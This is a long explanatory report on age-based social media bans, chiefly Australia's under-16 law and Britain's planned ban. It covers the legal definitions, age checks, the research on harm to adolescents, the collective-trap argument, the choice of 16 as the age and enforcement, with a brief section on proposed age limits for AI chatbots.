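# Age-based social media bans and what they suggest for restricting young people's use of AI

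## What an age-based social media ban is and where such bans exist

A social media ban for young people is a law that sets a minimum age for holding a social media account and makes platforms responsible for keeping younger users out. The first ban for under-16s took effect in Australia on 10 December 2025. Perrino (2026), who tracks such restrictions with colleagues at the non-profit Internet Society, reports in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that more than 60 countries were formally exploring them by October 2026. Some governments have since begun to ask whether AI chatbots, programs that use generative AI to hold a conversation, need an age limit too.

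These laws are narrower than the word "ban" suggests. The Australian law regulates accounts and fines companies. It does not punish a 14-year-old for looking at Instagram, or a parent for permitting it.

### What the law forbids, and to whom

When the Australian government introduced its bill, Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, said platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from "creating or holding an account" (Euronews, 2024). "Reasonable steps" means that a platform is responsible for the quality of its systems, not for every child who gets past them. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, enforces the duty. Because the word "holding" extends the duty to accounts that children opened years ago, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had removed more than 1.5 million Australian accounts by November 2026, though some people had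 more than one, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts*.

The duty applies to "age-restricted" platforms. In *Banning what exactly?*, the children's rights organisation CRIN breaks the legal definition into three conditions: a significant purpose of the service must be online social interaction between two or more users, users must be able to link to or interact with one another, and they must be able to post material. A messaging app or an online game with a chat window can meet all three. However, the Act lets the communications minister narrow the definition through rules, and those rules exempt services built mainly for messaging or playing games.

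Children in Australia can also still legally watch public videos in a browser without logging in, because the Australian duty concerns accounts. The British government, whose own ban starts in 2027, regards this as a loophole. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on social media regulations* (2026), the culture secretary told Parliament on 8 December that further rules would stop platforms from pushing infinite feeds to logged-out users.

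British ministers also define the covered platforms differently, by their design. The test in *Childhood first* (2026), published by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, covers platforms where users see content from other users and which have either an infinite feed or persuasive features, such as visible likes, disappearing "stories" and recommendation algorithms, alongside a prominent way to interact. The government expects this to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Children can still use messaging apps, Spotify and the language-learning app Duolingo.

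When a ban applies only to platforms with certain design features, companies can avoid it by removing them. Nandy described the choice as one between doing that and ending accounts for under-16s. Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would let a new Digital Safety Commission exempt platforms that prove their safeguards for children are adequate, as Burns (2026) explains in *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?*. None of the three Australian conditions concerns feeds, so a platform there cannot avoid the ban just by changing its feed.

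Every version of the law requires platforms to work out who is under age. This is called age assurance, and it takes three forms. Age verification uses a firm record, such as an identity document or a bank's data. Age estimation predicts age from a physical trait, usually with a face scan. Age inference predicts it from behaviour or account data. Children get past all three to some degree, which is called circumvention. They use a false birthdate, an older sibling's account or a VPN (a service that hides the user's location).

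Social media also differ from alcohol and cigarettes in that a teenager values an app largely because friends use it, which economists call a network effect. Whether that teenager leaves therefore depends on how many others leave, and the share of peers who would have to leave first is the compliance threshold. Perrino lists this need for collective buy-in among the main difficulties of enforcing a ban.

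### Parental consent, feature restrictions and safety duties

Governments have three other main tools for protecting children online, and many laws that newspapers call bans are really one of these or a mixture.

Under a parental consent law, a parent decides whether a minor can open a social media account. Utah, Texas, Arkansas and Louisiana have all tried to require such consent, according to *How will bans on social media affect children?* (Turner Lee, Stewart and Oxenstierna, 2025). An Australian-style ban takes that choice away from families, as would the Canadian bill, which Burns notes has no parental override. Other governments combine the two approaches. The Danish proposal sets the age at 15 but lets a parent agree from 13. Brazil requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to those of their parents, according to *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*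 (Hürriyet Daily News).

A feature restriction leaves the child on the service but switches off particular functions. California and New York have targeted "addictive feeds" for minors in this way. China's "minor mode" combines device controls with screen-time limits that vary by age, according to The London Weekly's *From Australia to Europe, governments crack down on children's social media use*. Britain plans to use feature restrictions alongside its ban. Users aged 16 and 17, who may hold accounts, will have an overnight curfew and no autoplay unless they change the settings. Courts and settlements can produce the same result without a new statute. Meta's agreement with US states in August 2026, worth up to US$18 billion, requires it to restrict young people's scrolling time, according to The Straits Times' *Australia seeks global alliance to fight Big Tech on child harms* (2026).

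A safety duty regulates the product and protects users of all ages. Australia passed one, the Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November 2026. It takes effect in a year and carries fines of up to 5% of global revenue, as Reuters reported in *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The bill, as The Straits Times described it a month earlier, would require providers, from social networks to AI chatbots, to assess foreseeable risks every year and reduce them, with added protection for under-18s. Anika Wells, the current communications minister, compared this to expecting toy makers to check for choking hazards.

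Much of the debate about bans is over which of these tools should come first. Turner Lee and colleagues object that a ban targets access instead of platform behaviour, although addictive design and dangerous content harm adults too. They also quote eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant's reply that delaying accounts "won't solve everything" but adds friction where there was none. Australia now has both a ban and a general duty in law, which suggests that countries need not choose between them. An age limit is easier to state, though, while a general duty requires much more work from a regulator because someone has to judge whether each company's risk assessment is any good.

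### From 13 to 16

Before 2025 the usual minimum age for social media was 13, which came from privacy law. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. Most large platforms found it simpler to ban younger children in their terms of use. Platforms and laws in other countries followed, and *Too young to scroll* (2025), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, identifies 13 as the most common threshold. In the EU, the age at which children can agree to data processing without a parent ranges from 13 to 16, depending on the country.

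So the minimum age of 13 had little to do with evidence about how social media affect 13-year-olds, and platforms rarely checked users' ages. Euronews cited eSafety research that found nearly half of Australian 8- to 12-year-olds used short-form video apps such as Snapchat and TikTok.

Wells said in the Australian Government's *National Press Club address Q&A* that Australia's age limit of 16 came from a parents' campaign called 36 Months, which asked for 36 months to be added to the platforms' minimum age of 13. Rowland introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, and the Australian Human Rights Commission came out against a blanket ban the same day. A Senate committee gave the public 24 hours to comment, received over 15,000 submissions, most of them opposed, and held its hearing on 25 November. Both houses had passed the bill by 29 November, with support from Labor and the opposition Coalition,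 according to the timeline in The Policymaker's *The policy cycle propelled social media age restrictions*. The platforms had a little over a year to prepare.

Other countries seem to have taken both the idea of a ban and the approximate age limit from Australia. In *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026), the OECD notes that almost all proposals set the limit at 15 or 16, and it suspects that Australia "anchored the debate".

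### Where the laws stand in December 2026

Counts of these laws vary widely, partly because they go out of date within months and partly because each counts something different. In April 2026 the OECD found some kind of activity in 25 countries and laws in force in three (Australia, Brazil and Indonesia). In July the news agency AFP counted more than 20 countries, five with restrictions in force. By October Perrino had counted more than 60, including countries that had only begun to explore the matter, but found bans operating in seven. Perrino's broader count mostly measures political interest. All of these counts include Brazil, although its linked accounts are closer to parental supervision than to a ban.

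Individual entries change quickly too. In June, CEPA (2026), a think tank that maps these laws, reported only that Egypt's parliament planned to draft a law. By October, Perrino listed Egypt among eleven countries that had passed or implemented a national restriction. The United Arab Emirates, another of the eleven, set its age limit at 15 (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*). France was not on the list, although its lawmakers had scheduled a vote on an under-15 ban for 21 July (AFP, 2026, *Countries move to ban social media for children*).

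| Place | Minimum age | Status and start date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | In force since 10 December 2025 | Turner Lee and colleagues |
| Brazil | 16 for an account without a linked parent | Law of March 2026 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Indonesia | 16 | In force by April 2026 | OECD |
| United Arab Emirates | 15 | Ban announced in June 2026 | Tusing |
| Malaysia | 16 | Start moved from June 2026 to January 2027 | Perrino |
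| United Kingdom | 16 | Regulations before Parliament since 8 December 2026; start on 26 May 2027 | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Canada | 16 | Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026; no law by October | Burns, Perrino |
| France | 15 | Bill; no law by October 2026 | AFP, Perrino |
| Denmark | 15, or 13 with a parent's consent | Proposal of October 2025; no law a year later | Turner Lee and colleagues, Perrino |
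| European Union | 13, with restrictions up to 15 | Proposed KIDS Act | Perrino |
| United States | No national ban; 14 in Florida | Florida free to enforce during a lawsuit (December 2025) | Turner Lee and colleagues |

Spain and Greece said early in 2026 that they were working on bans. In June, Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) still listed both among the countries advancing legislation, along with Norway and Türkiye. Perrino's October list included no law from either Spain or Greece.

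The European entries may all change together. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 in a non-binding resolution. The KIDS Act would ban use only below 13, with restrictions below 15, and would override national proposals across the 27 member states. A French or Danish ban could therefore stop applying soon after it passes.

In the United States, most of the legislation has come from the states, and their laws are quickly challenged in court. Two bills in Congress would set a national minimum age, the Kids Off Social Media Act at 13 and the RESET Act at 16. Neither had passed when Turner Lee and colleagues wrote in December 2025.

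Malaysia's delay shows how much a ban depends on the companies. Ministers postponed the start after platforms declined to carry out the required checks against official identity documents and raised concerns about data security. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose a full ban. Perrino concludes that governments prefer rules on safe design to outright bans, and counts Canada's Bill C-34 among the alternatives to a ban. That classification seems a stretch, because the bill sets a minimum age for accounts and binds the platforms, which makes it a ban with a way out, much like the British one.

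The early Australian results have not slowed this, even though Xinhua reported in June that more than 85% of under-16s in one study were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban.

### Why AI entered the debate

Later sections distinguish two kinds of AI chatbot. A general-purpose assistant is built for many tasks, such as helping with homework or suggesting recipes. An AI companion is one that a company designs, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. The same chatbot can be both, depending on who is using it. Neither kind fits easily under the laws above, because the Australian and British definitions were written for services where users interact with one another or see what others have posted, and a child alone with a chatbot does neither.

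AI came into the debate largely through that gap. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 did not cover one-to-one conversations with a chatbot unless the chatbot shared information with other users. In February 2026 the technology minister, Liz Kendall, promised to close the loophole, as Insurance Journal reported in *UK Eyes Rapid Ban on Social Media for Under 16s*. Kendall said that some children were forming relationships with AI systems that were not designed with child safety in mind. Around the same time, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was found to be producing sexualised images of people without their consent, which added to the pressure. In Burns's article, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, describes a "social media hangover" among legislators, who think they acted too slowly on social media and do not want to repeat the mistake. Juan Londoño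 of the libertarian Cato Institute responds there that keeping children from chatbots is like keeping them from Google search. Governments have nevertheless started to act. The European Parliament's resolution asked for a minimum age of 13 for AI companions as well as social networks. Britain plans to bar under-18s from romantic companion chatbots, as Smalley (2026) reported in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*. Wells has not ruled out age limits on chatbots in Australia, according to Ammon News' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work*.

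## Why governments chose an age limit

Ministers in Australia and Britain have defended their bans with much the same argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Social media harms many adolescents.
2. Parents cannot solve the problem one family at a time.
3. Rules on platform design would come too late or do too little.
4. Younger teenagers are more vulnerable than older ones.
5. So children should wait until 16 to hold an account.

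Michelle Rowland made most of these claims when she introduced the Australian bill. According to the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 second reading speech* (2024), almost two-thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had seen extremely harmful material online, such as violence or content about drug abuse, suicide or self-harm. Rowland conceded that many young people use social media without ill effects and that the bill was no "magic pill". That figure doesn't measure how the material affected the teenagers who saw it, which is what most of the research and debate has been about.

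### Does social media harm adolescents?

The best-known case for harm is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt argues that smartphones and social media displaced play and face-to-face friendship between about 2010 and 2015, and that this is why depression among American teenagers more than doubled between 2010 and 2021. He attributes the harm to lost sleep, less time with friends, broken attention and addiction, and his proposed remedies include no social media before 16. Australian politicians and media personalities used the book to call for a ban, while academic critics accused Haidt of cherry-picking research, according to an explainer from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025).

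In one of the most widely read critiques, a 2024 review in *Nature*, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that two trends rising together do not show that one caused the other, and that large studies mostly find associations that are small, mixed or absent. Where studies do find a link over time, it may be because teenagers who are already struggling turn to social media more.

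Much of the evidence that the link between digital technology use and well-being is small comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who in 2019 analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which answers they count as well-being and which background factors they control for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis across that whole range instead of picking one. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being. But the figure combines social media with other screen use, and light users with heavy ones, so it could hide a larger effect on some teenagers.

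Two studies by economists get closer to cause and effect. Facebook opened to US colleges in stages from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had it with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a person's score from the average), about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In an experiment with about 2,700 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users' reported well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone.

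Smaller trials report larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting down or quitting reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41), after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. Almost half of the variation between the trials came from real differences in the effect, so the average may describe few of them well. Participants in such trials also know that they are giving up social media and may expect to feel better. Some older experiments found little effect. In one, described in the University of Wollongong's *Governments are pushing teen social media bans*, 143 undergraduates either limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes a day or changed nothing. After a month the two groups did not differ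 on most measures, though loneliness fell slightly among those who cut down.

A trial that takes individuals off social media leaves their friends on it, so it doesn't closely resemble a ban. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains that effects on an interacting group can differ greatly from effects on one member. In its example from a nationwide Facebook experiment in the US, the effect on society was more than five times the effect on individuals. The paper was discussing collective outcomes such as polarisation, so that multiplier can't be assumed to hold for depression. The Facebook rollout is a better guide here because it reached whole campuses at once. Its estimate is close to the one from paying individuals to leave, but it concerns college students before smartphones were common.

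The study whose participants most resemble the children covered by Australia's law appeared six months after the ban began. For *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,195 Melbourne children every year from about age 9 to 19. They compared social media use in one year with mental health in the next, adjusting for earlier symptoms, bullying, sleep and support from parents. High depressive symptoms a year later were more common among teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for under an hour, by about 6 in every 100. With the relative risk of 1.29, this implies roughly 28 in 100 compared with 22. The results for anxiety were inconclusive overall, and self-harm showed no clear pattern. Participants estimated their own hours, and about four in five missed at least one answer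 over the decade, which the researchers filled in statistically. Unmeasured differences between heavy and light users could also explain part of the gap.

Amanda Third, who co-directs the Young and Resilient Research Centre at Western Sydney University and sits on advisory boards at Google and Snapchat, accepts that there is a small correlation. But in *How Social Media and Chatbot Bans Could Backfire* (Spichak, 2026), she says the idea of a causal link is "dead and buried". That seems too strong, given the Facebook rollout and the randomised trials. The evidence fits better with heavy use causing modest harm on average and more harm to some teenagers. That harm probably explains only part of the rise that Haidt describes.

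Some harms are objectionable whether or not social media use correlates with depression. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a consultation by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites a 2018 survey of 40,000 British children by the NSPCC, a child protection charity. The survey found that 24% had livestreamed, and 6% of those had received requests to remove or change their clothes. Such requests are at least as much a reason to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers as to close accounts.

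### Why parents cannot act alone: the collective trap

Parents told Australian officials that they felt overwhelmed, according to the Australian Government's *Social Media Age Limit* (2024), the official impact analysis of the ban. Better advice might help with that, but even a well-informed parent with plenty of energy would still face what some economists call a collective trap, in which many people use a product because others use it, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

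Social media can make things worse for people who stay off it, because each friend who joins moves more of the conversation to a place they cannot see. Most network effects don't harm non-users in this way. An extra Uber driver, for example, does no harm to people who never take taxis. A student who would be happiest if Instagram had never existed might stay off it while few friends use it. As more friends join, staying away gets lonelier, until joining becomes the less bad option. Instagram's usage figures then include the student, which makes the product look popular even though the student would prefer that it didn't exist.

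Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as before. They said they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so a student who gave a dishonest answer could miss a good deal or end up with a bad one. They then repeated the question, adding that they would ask the other participants at the university to deactivate too. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or need to receive, for all participants at the university to deactivate together.

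Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the average answers in US dollars:

| For four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Student leaves alone | Student needs $55 | Student needs $47 |
| Student leaves and some others probably do too | Student needs $39 | Student needs $37 |
| All participants leave together (users' answers) | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |
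| All participants leave together (non-users' answers included) | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Taken alone, the first row would imply that TikTok makes its users better off. But many users who wished the apps were gone stayed for fear of missing out, which was the main reason given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. Only 5% of respondents preferred a world without a maps app, which the researchers included as a check because it has no social side.

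The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where $6 is close to zero and only 46% of users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. The share of people who feel trapped also depends on how it is measured. Based on willingness to pay, 60% of TikTok users would rather have the app gone from campus, but 33% said they preferred a world without it when asked directly. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure (57%) than willingness to pay (46%).

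A mother who keeps her 13-year-old off Snapchat while the rest of the class stays on puts the child in the same position as a student who leaves alone. She might prefer that nobody in the class have it, but under a parental consent law each family decides separately, and each has a reason to say yes as long as the others do. A common minimum age can in principle take the whole class off the platform at once. It also lets parents point to the law instead of defending a personal opinion, and Rowland told Parliament that the bill would set a norm to support them. This argument holds even if social media does little damage to mental health, because it relies on what users themselves would prefer.

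The students were all 18 or older, however, and Bursztyn and colleagues warn that children's preferences may differ. They see the trap as an additional reason to restrict children's use, but doubt that broad bans make sense for adults, since many students did want the apps. They think their findings apply most directly to features that penalise people for staying away, such as TikTok's hiding of comments from people without an account. Some of the researchers have a stake in the idea because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

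The benefit also depends on most peers leaving. If few teenagers obey a ban, those who do face the drawbacks of leaving alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in the Harvard Gazette's *Would social media ban for children work here?*, estimates that about three-quarters must comply for a ban to work. Families can try to coordinate without a law. More than 180,000 in Britain have signed a pact, run by the grassroots group Smartphone Free Childhood, to delay smartphones until at least 14 and social media until 16. The pact helps a child only if enough families in the same class or friendship group have signed.

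### Why not fix the platforms instead?

Ministers gave two reasons for setting an age limit rather than relying on changes to the platforms. The first was the companies' record. According to the Australian impact analysis, self-regulation had led to uneven protection that relies on users to moderate one another. Announcing the British ban, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said tech giants "had their chance and failed" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). The second reason was time. Rowland told Parliament that something had to happen "in the immediate term" and treated a digital duty of care as separate work. The duty of care did take longer, passing two years after the ban.

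However, some of that delay was the government's own choice. Parliament passed the ban in eight days. Three days before the bill was introduced, a parliamentary committee on social media had published its final report, which proposed other ways to regulate the platforms and did not recommend a minimum age. *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* (Fraser and Griffiths, 2024), a briefing on the bill for members of parliament, noted the committee's conclusion that social media amplifies many harms but does not cause them. More than 140 researchers had signed a letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". The eSafety Commissioner had avoided endorsing a ban and compared going online with learning to swim, where children benefit more from lessons and guardrails than from staying out of the water.

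Politics helps explain why Australian ministers went ahead. The newspaper group News Corp campaigned for an under-16 limit under the slogan "Let Them Be Kids", and Third, a critic of the ban, believes that no party wanted to cross the company with an election approaching. But the policy also had wider support. The opposition had promised a ban too, and 77% of Australians backed the law in a YouGov poll cited by Turner Lee and colleagues. In their consultation, British officials acknowledged that part of a ban's appeal is that it is simple and easy to communicate.

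Design rules are also hard to write. Bursztyn and colleagues favour them but acknowledge that regulators may struggle to adjust recommendation algorithms. According to the New Zealand Government's *Reducing the risk of online harm to children*, officials compared a minimum age with "teen accounts", voluntary reporting by platforms and a duty of care. They preferred to start with a minimum age of 16 and compulsory child safety reporting, then add a broader safety framework later, the same order as in Australia.

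### Why 16?

Australian officials recommended a minimum age of 16 with no parental override. They had also considered keeping the platforms' unenforced minimum of 13 and adopting South Australia's plan for a minimum of 14 with parental consent required until 16. In a New South Wales government survey, 87% of respondents supported an age limit, and 16 was the age they suggested most often.

The Australian Government also gave a scientific reason in its fact sheet on the *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, referring to growing evidence that by 16 young people are "beyond the most vulnerable stage of adolescence". The only study it cited there was *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022).

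Orben and colleagues followed 17,409 people in Britain aged 10 to 21, who reported their social media use and life satisfaction once a year. They tested whether people who used social media more than was usual for them in one year were less satisfied than expected the next. They found this only for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19, and they called the effects small. They also found a small effect in the other direction, with people who were less satisfied than usual going on to use social media more.

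Ministers mentioned the two younger windows but not the one at 19, although its estimate (a drop of 0.16 points in life satisfaction for each step up the scale of use) is about as large as the peaks for girls at 12 (0.14) and boys at 15 (0.18). Read literally, the study would support a limit of 14 for girls and 16 for boys, with some worry about 19-year-olds of both sexes. *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* similarly argues that such results imply different limits for girls and boys and do not translate easily into policy. It is also uncertain whether the difference between the sexes is real. *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Lien and Feng, 2026) pooled 59 studies with 547,697 participants and found no significant difference by gender in how social media use relates to mental health. The lowest single limit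 that covers both early windows is 16.

The Melbourne study supports protecting younger teenagers more than it supports a limit of 16. Vijayakumar and colleagues found the largest risks at ages 12 and 13 for both sexes. Among girls of that age, the share with high depressive symptoms a year later was nearly 11 percentage points higher for heavy users than for light users (plausible range about 3 to 19). The gaps shrank in later adolescence. An enforced limit of 14 would cover ages 12 and 13, and enforcing the existing limit of 13 would cover 12-year-olds. In Britain, 81% of children aged 10 to 12 use at least one social media app despite the platforms' own rules.

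Brain research does not settle the age limit either. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 1.6 million Instagram posts and found that adolescents respond more strongly to likes than adults do. In an experiment with 194 people, losing likes also lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. But these results compare teenagers with adults, not 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, and the paper recommends digital skills programmes. The brain regions that handle social life develop from about age 9 until the early or mid-20s, and *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* argues from this that no age is ideal for a first exposure to social media.

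The British government relied more on the idea that children's ability and right to decide for themselves grow with age. In its July response to the consultation, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), it says the overnight curfew and other default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds are meant to avoid a "cliff-edge", in which teenagers go from no access to full access on a birthday. The government thereby concedes that nothing special happens at 16. A limit of 16 is reasonable, but a limit of 15 would be too, and arguably so would 14.

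### Acting before the evidence is settled

Many supporters of the bans accept that the science is incomplete but think governments should act anyway. Coram, a British children's charity, supports a minimum age of at least 16 as a precaution. Supporters argue that children could suffer serious harm while researchers spend years looking for proof, whereas a teenager who waits until 16 loses only a few years of using an app. They add that the companies should not benefit from doubt they help to create. The Australian impact analysis suggested that the evidence is thin partly because platforms do not share their own research on users.

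Critics reply that a ban carries risks too, so a cautious government should look at both sides. Among those who warned that it could do more harm than good were the NSPCC, the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images, and the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity. These are not groups that take online harm lightly. They fear that children will move to riskier services, or hide what they see from adults because they are breaking a rule. The eSafety Commissioner had raised both concerns before the law passed. Officials also heard that social media matters especially to LGBTQI+, First Nations, neurodivergent and rural young people, for whom a replacement may be harder to find. (Whether a ban violates children's rights is a separate question, for the courts.)

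The case for an age limit depends heavily on how much young people lose by waiting. Orben and colleagues found that 10- to 15-year-olds who used social media very little were not routinely less satisfied than those who used it slightly more. Among 16- to 21-year-olds, very light users did report lower satisfaction than moderate ones. Ben Singh, who led a study of after-school social media use in *JAMA Pediatrics*, likewise found that avoiding it completely is not always protective, especially for older adolescents, according to MediaCat's *Labelling social media 'addictive' is too simplistic, says researcher*. So the average 13-year-old seems to lose little by waiting, while someone approaching 16 seems to lose more. These averages don't show how much an isolated teenager would lose if their only supportive friends are online.

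The precautionary case for a ban is stronger when the government commits to finding out whether it was wrong. Australia's law requires a review within two years of the ban taking effect. The research charity Wellcome will fund independent studies of how the British ban affects mental health, involving tens of thousands of teenagers.

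## What the laws require of platforms

The Australian ban rests on section 63D of the Online Safety Act, which requires providers of age-restricted platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent Australian children under 16 from having accounts. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which platforms are age-restricted and which steps are reasonable. Britain has borrowed the idea but answers both questions differently.

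### Which services the Australian law covers

A service is age-restricted if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its sole purpose, or a significant one, is to let two or more users interact socially online.
2. Users can link to or interact with other users.
3. Users can post material.
4. It has at least one of the design features that the communications minister added in March 2026.
5. It is not one of the types of service that the minister has excluded.

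The first condition largely determines which platforms the law covers, since almost any website with a comments section meets the second and third. Business dealings don't count as social interaction, and a platform can't avoid the law by arguing that its real purpose is to sell advertising. Social interaction only has to be a significant purpose, not the main one, so YouTube can meet the condition even though most people probably open it to watch videos.

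The minister's July 2025 rules exclude services whose sole or primary purpose is messaging, email or calls, online games, product reviews and technical support, professional networking, education or health. They also exclude services that schools use to communicate with families, or that health providers use to communicate with patients. Because the test is a service's main purpose, the status of mixed services can be disputed. Snap, for example, has described Snapchat as mainly a messaging app, but eSafety treats it as age-restricted.

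According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), its first compliance report, the regulator has concentrated on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. All ten promised to take steps to comply, although some dispute that they meet the definition or have gone to court over the law. According to Cliffipedia's *Online Safety Amendment*, ministers had planned to leave YouTube out, but on 30 July 2025, days after Google threatened to sue, they announced that they would include it on eSafety's advice.

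eSafety's list is only its opinion, because the Act gives it no power to declare that a service is age-restricted. Every other service operating in Australia has to assess itself. Several have told eSafety that they think the duty applies to them, including Bluesky, Yubo, Wizz, Lemon8, Bigo Live and the dating company Match. Self-assessment means that the duty applies to a new app as soon as it meets the conditions, even if nobody at eSafety has heard of it. It also means that an app can get the answer wrong and not find out until the regulator comes asking.

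### The rule of March 2026

The fourth condition was added after the ban. The minister registered it on 25 March 2026 as an amendment to the 2025 rules, and it took effect the next day. To be covered by the duty, a platform must now also have a "recommender feature", which uses information about people to choose what to show them, or a "logged-in feature", meaning an endless feed, feedback such as likes, or posts that disappear after a time. A service with neither falls outside the duty, as Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026 enter into force* explains.

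The government presented the rule as a way to aim the law at addictive or otherwise harmful design. Because the rule adds a condition, it can only narrow the law's coverage and cannot add harmful services that the older conditions missed. eSafety reassessed the ten big platforms and found that the law still covered all of them. The services the rule exempted are probably small, such as a hobby forum that shows posts in date order and has no likes.

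Unlike the original Act, the rule lets platforms avoid coverage in theory by changing their features. Changing the feed alone would not be enough, because likes, disappearing posts or personal recommendations would each keep a platform inside the definition. TikTok would have to remove most of its current service to fall outside it.

### What counts as reasonable steps

Parliament's 2024 bill left the choice of age-checking technology to guidelines from the regulator, eSafety, as Fraser and Griffiths noted in their briefing for members of parliament. eSafety published the guidelines in September 2025, three months before the ban began.

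Those guidelines ask for a layered or "waterfall" approach, in which a platform combines several checks and moves to a stronger one where doubt remains. If a 15-year-old passes a face scan and a parent then reports the account, the platform should ask for stronger evidence, such as a check against bank records or an identity document, rather than simply offer another face scan. Platforms also cannot rely only on the birthdate a user types in.

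Whether a company has done enough depends on the combined effect of its steps, what is technically feasible and the nature of its service. A platform can comply even if some under-16s remain on it, and removing many of them doesn't guarantee compliance. By mid-December 2025 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but eSafety warned against treating that number as evidence of compliance. It also said that removing only active accounts would have broken the law, because a child locked out of one account could have gone back to an old, inactive one.

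In its first report, the regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about several practices, including weak age checks that children could retry until they passed. Some platforms also made it hard for parents to report a child's account by asking for proof of parenthood, such as a lawyer's letter, even where they required less from a parent vouching that a child was 16 or older. eSafety said it needed further evidence to establish a breach.

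The "reasonable steps" standard is vague, which makes it slow to enforce. A fine for each underage account would be much simpler to apply, but it would push platforms to demand identity documents from everyone, because a single mistake would cost them money. The "reasonable steps" standard allows for honest errors, but it also gives companies that want to do very little plenty of room to argue that they have complied.

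### Privacy, parents and children

Under the Act, platforms may not use data collected for an age check for other purposes, such as advertising, unless the person gives specific consent or a narrow exception applies, and they must destroy the data once they have used it. Section 63DB bars platforms from requiring a government identity document as proof of age unless they also offer a reasonable alternative. Section 63DA lets the minister name kinds of information that platforms may not collect. Both the eSafety Commissioner and the Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy law, can demand information to check compliance. Platforms therefore have to keep proof that their systems work without keeping the selfies and documents used to check ages.

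Children commit no offence by having an account, and neither do parents who help them. Organisations that eSafety consulted still feared that a 14-year-old facing cyberbullying would not report it if that meant losing the account, so eSafety promised not to tell platforms that a particular complainant is under 16.

Parents cannot give permission either, but if a mother decides to help her 14-year-old keep an account, the law does nothing to her.

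### Enforcing the ban

eSafety started using its powers on 11 December 2025, the day after the ban took effect, when it sent the platforms notices that they had to answer by law. By March it had issued 23 such notices to the ten platforms. If the answers point to a breach, it has several options:

- It can publish a statement that a platform has broken the law.
- It can accept an enforceable undertaking, a binding promise by the company to take further action.
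- It can issue an infringement notice, a penalty that does not need a court case.
- It can ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty, which under the original Act could reach A$49.5 million.

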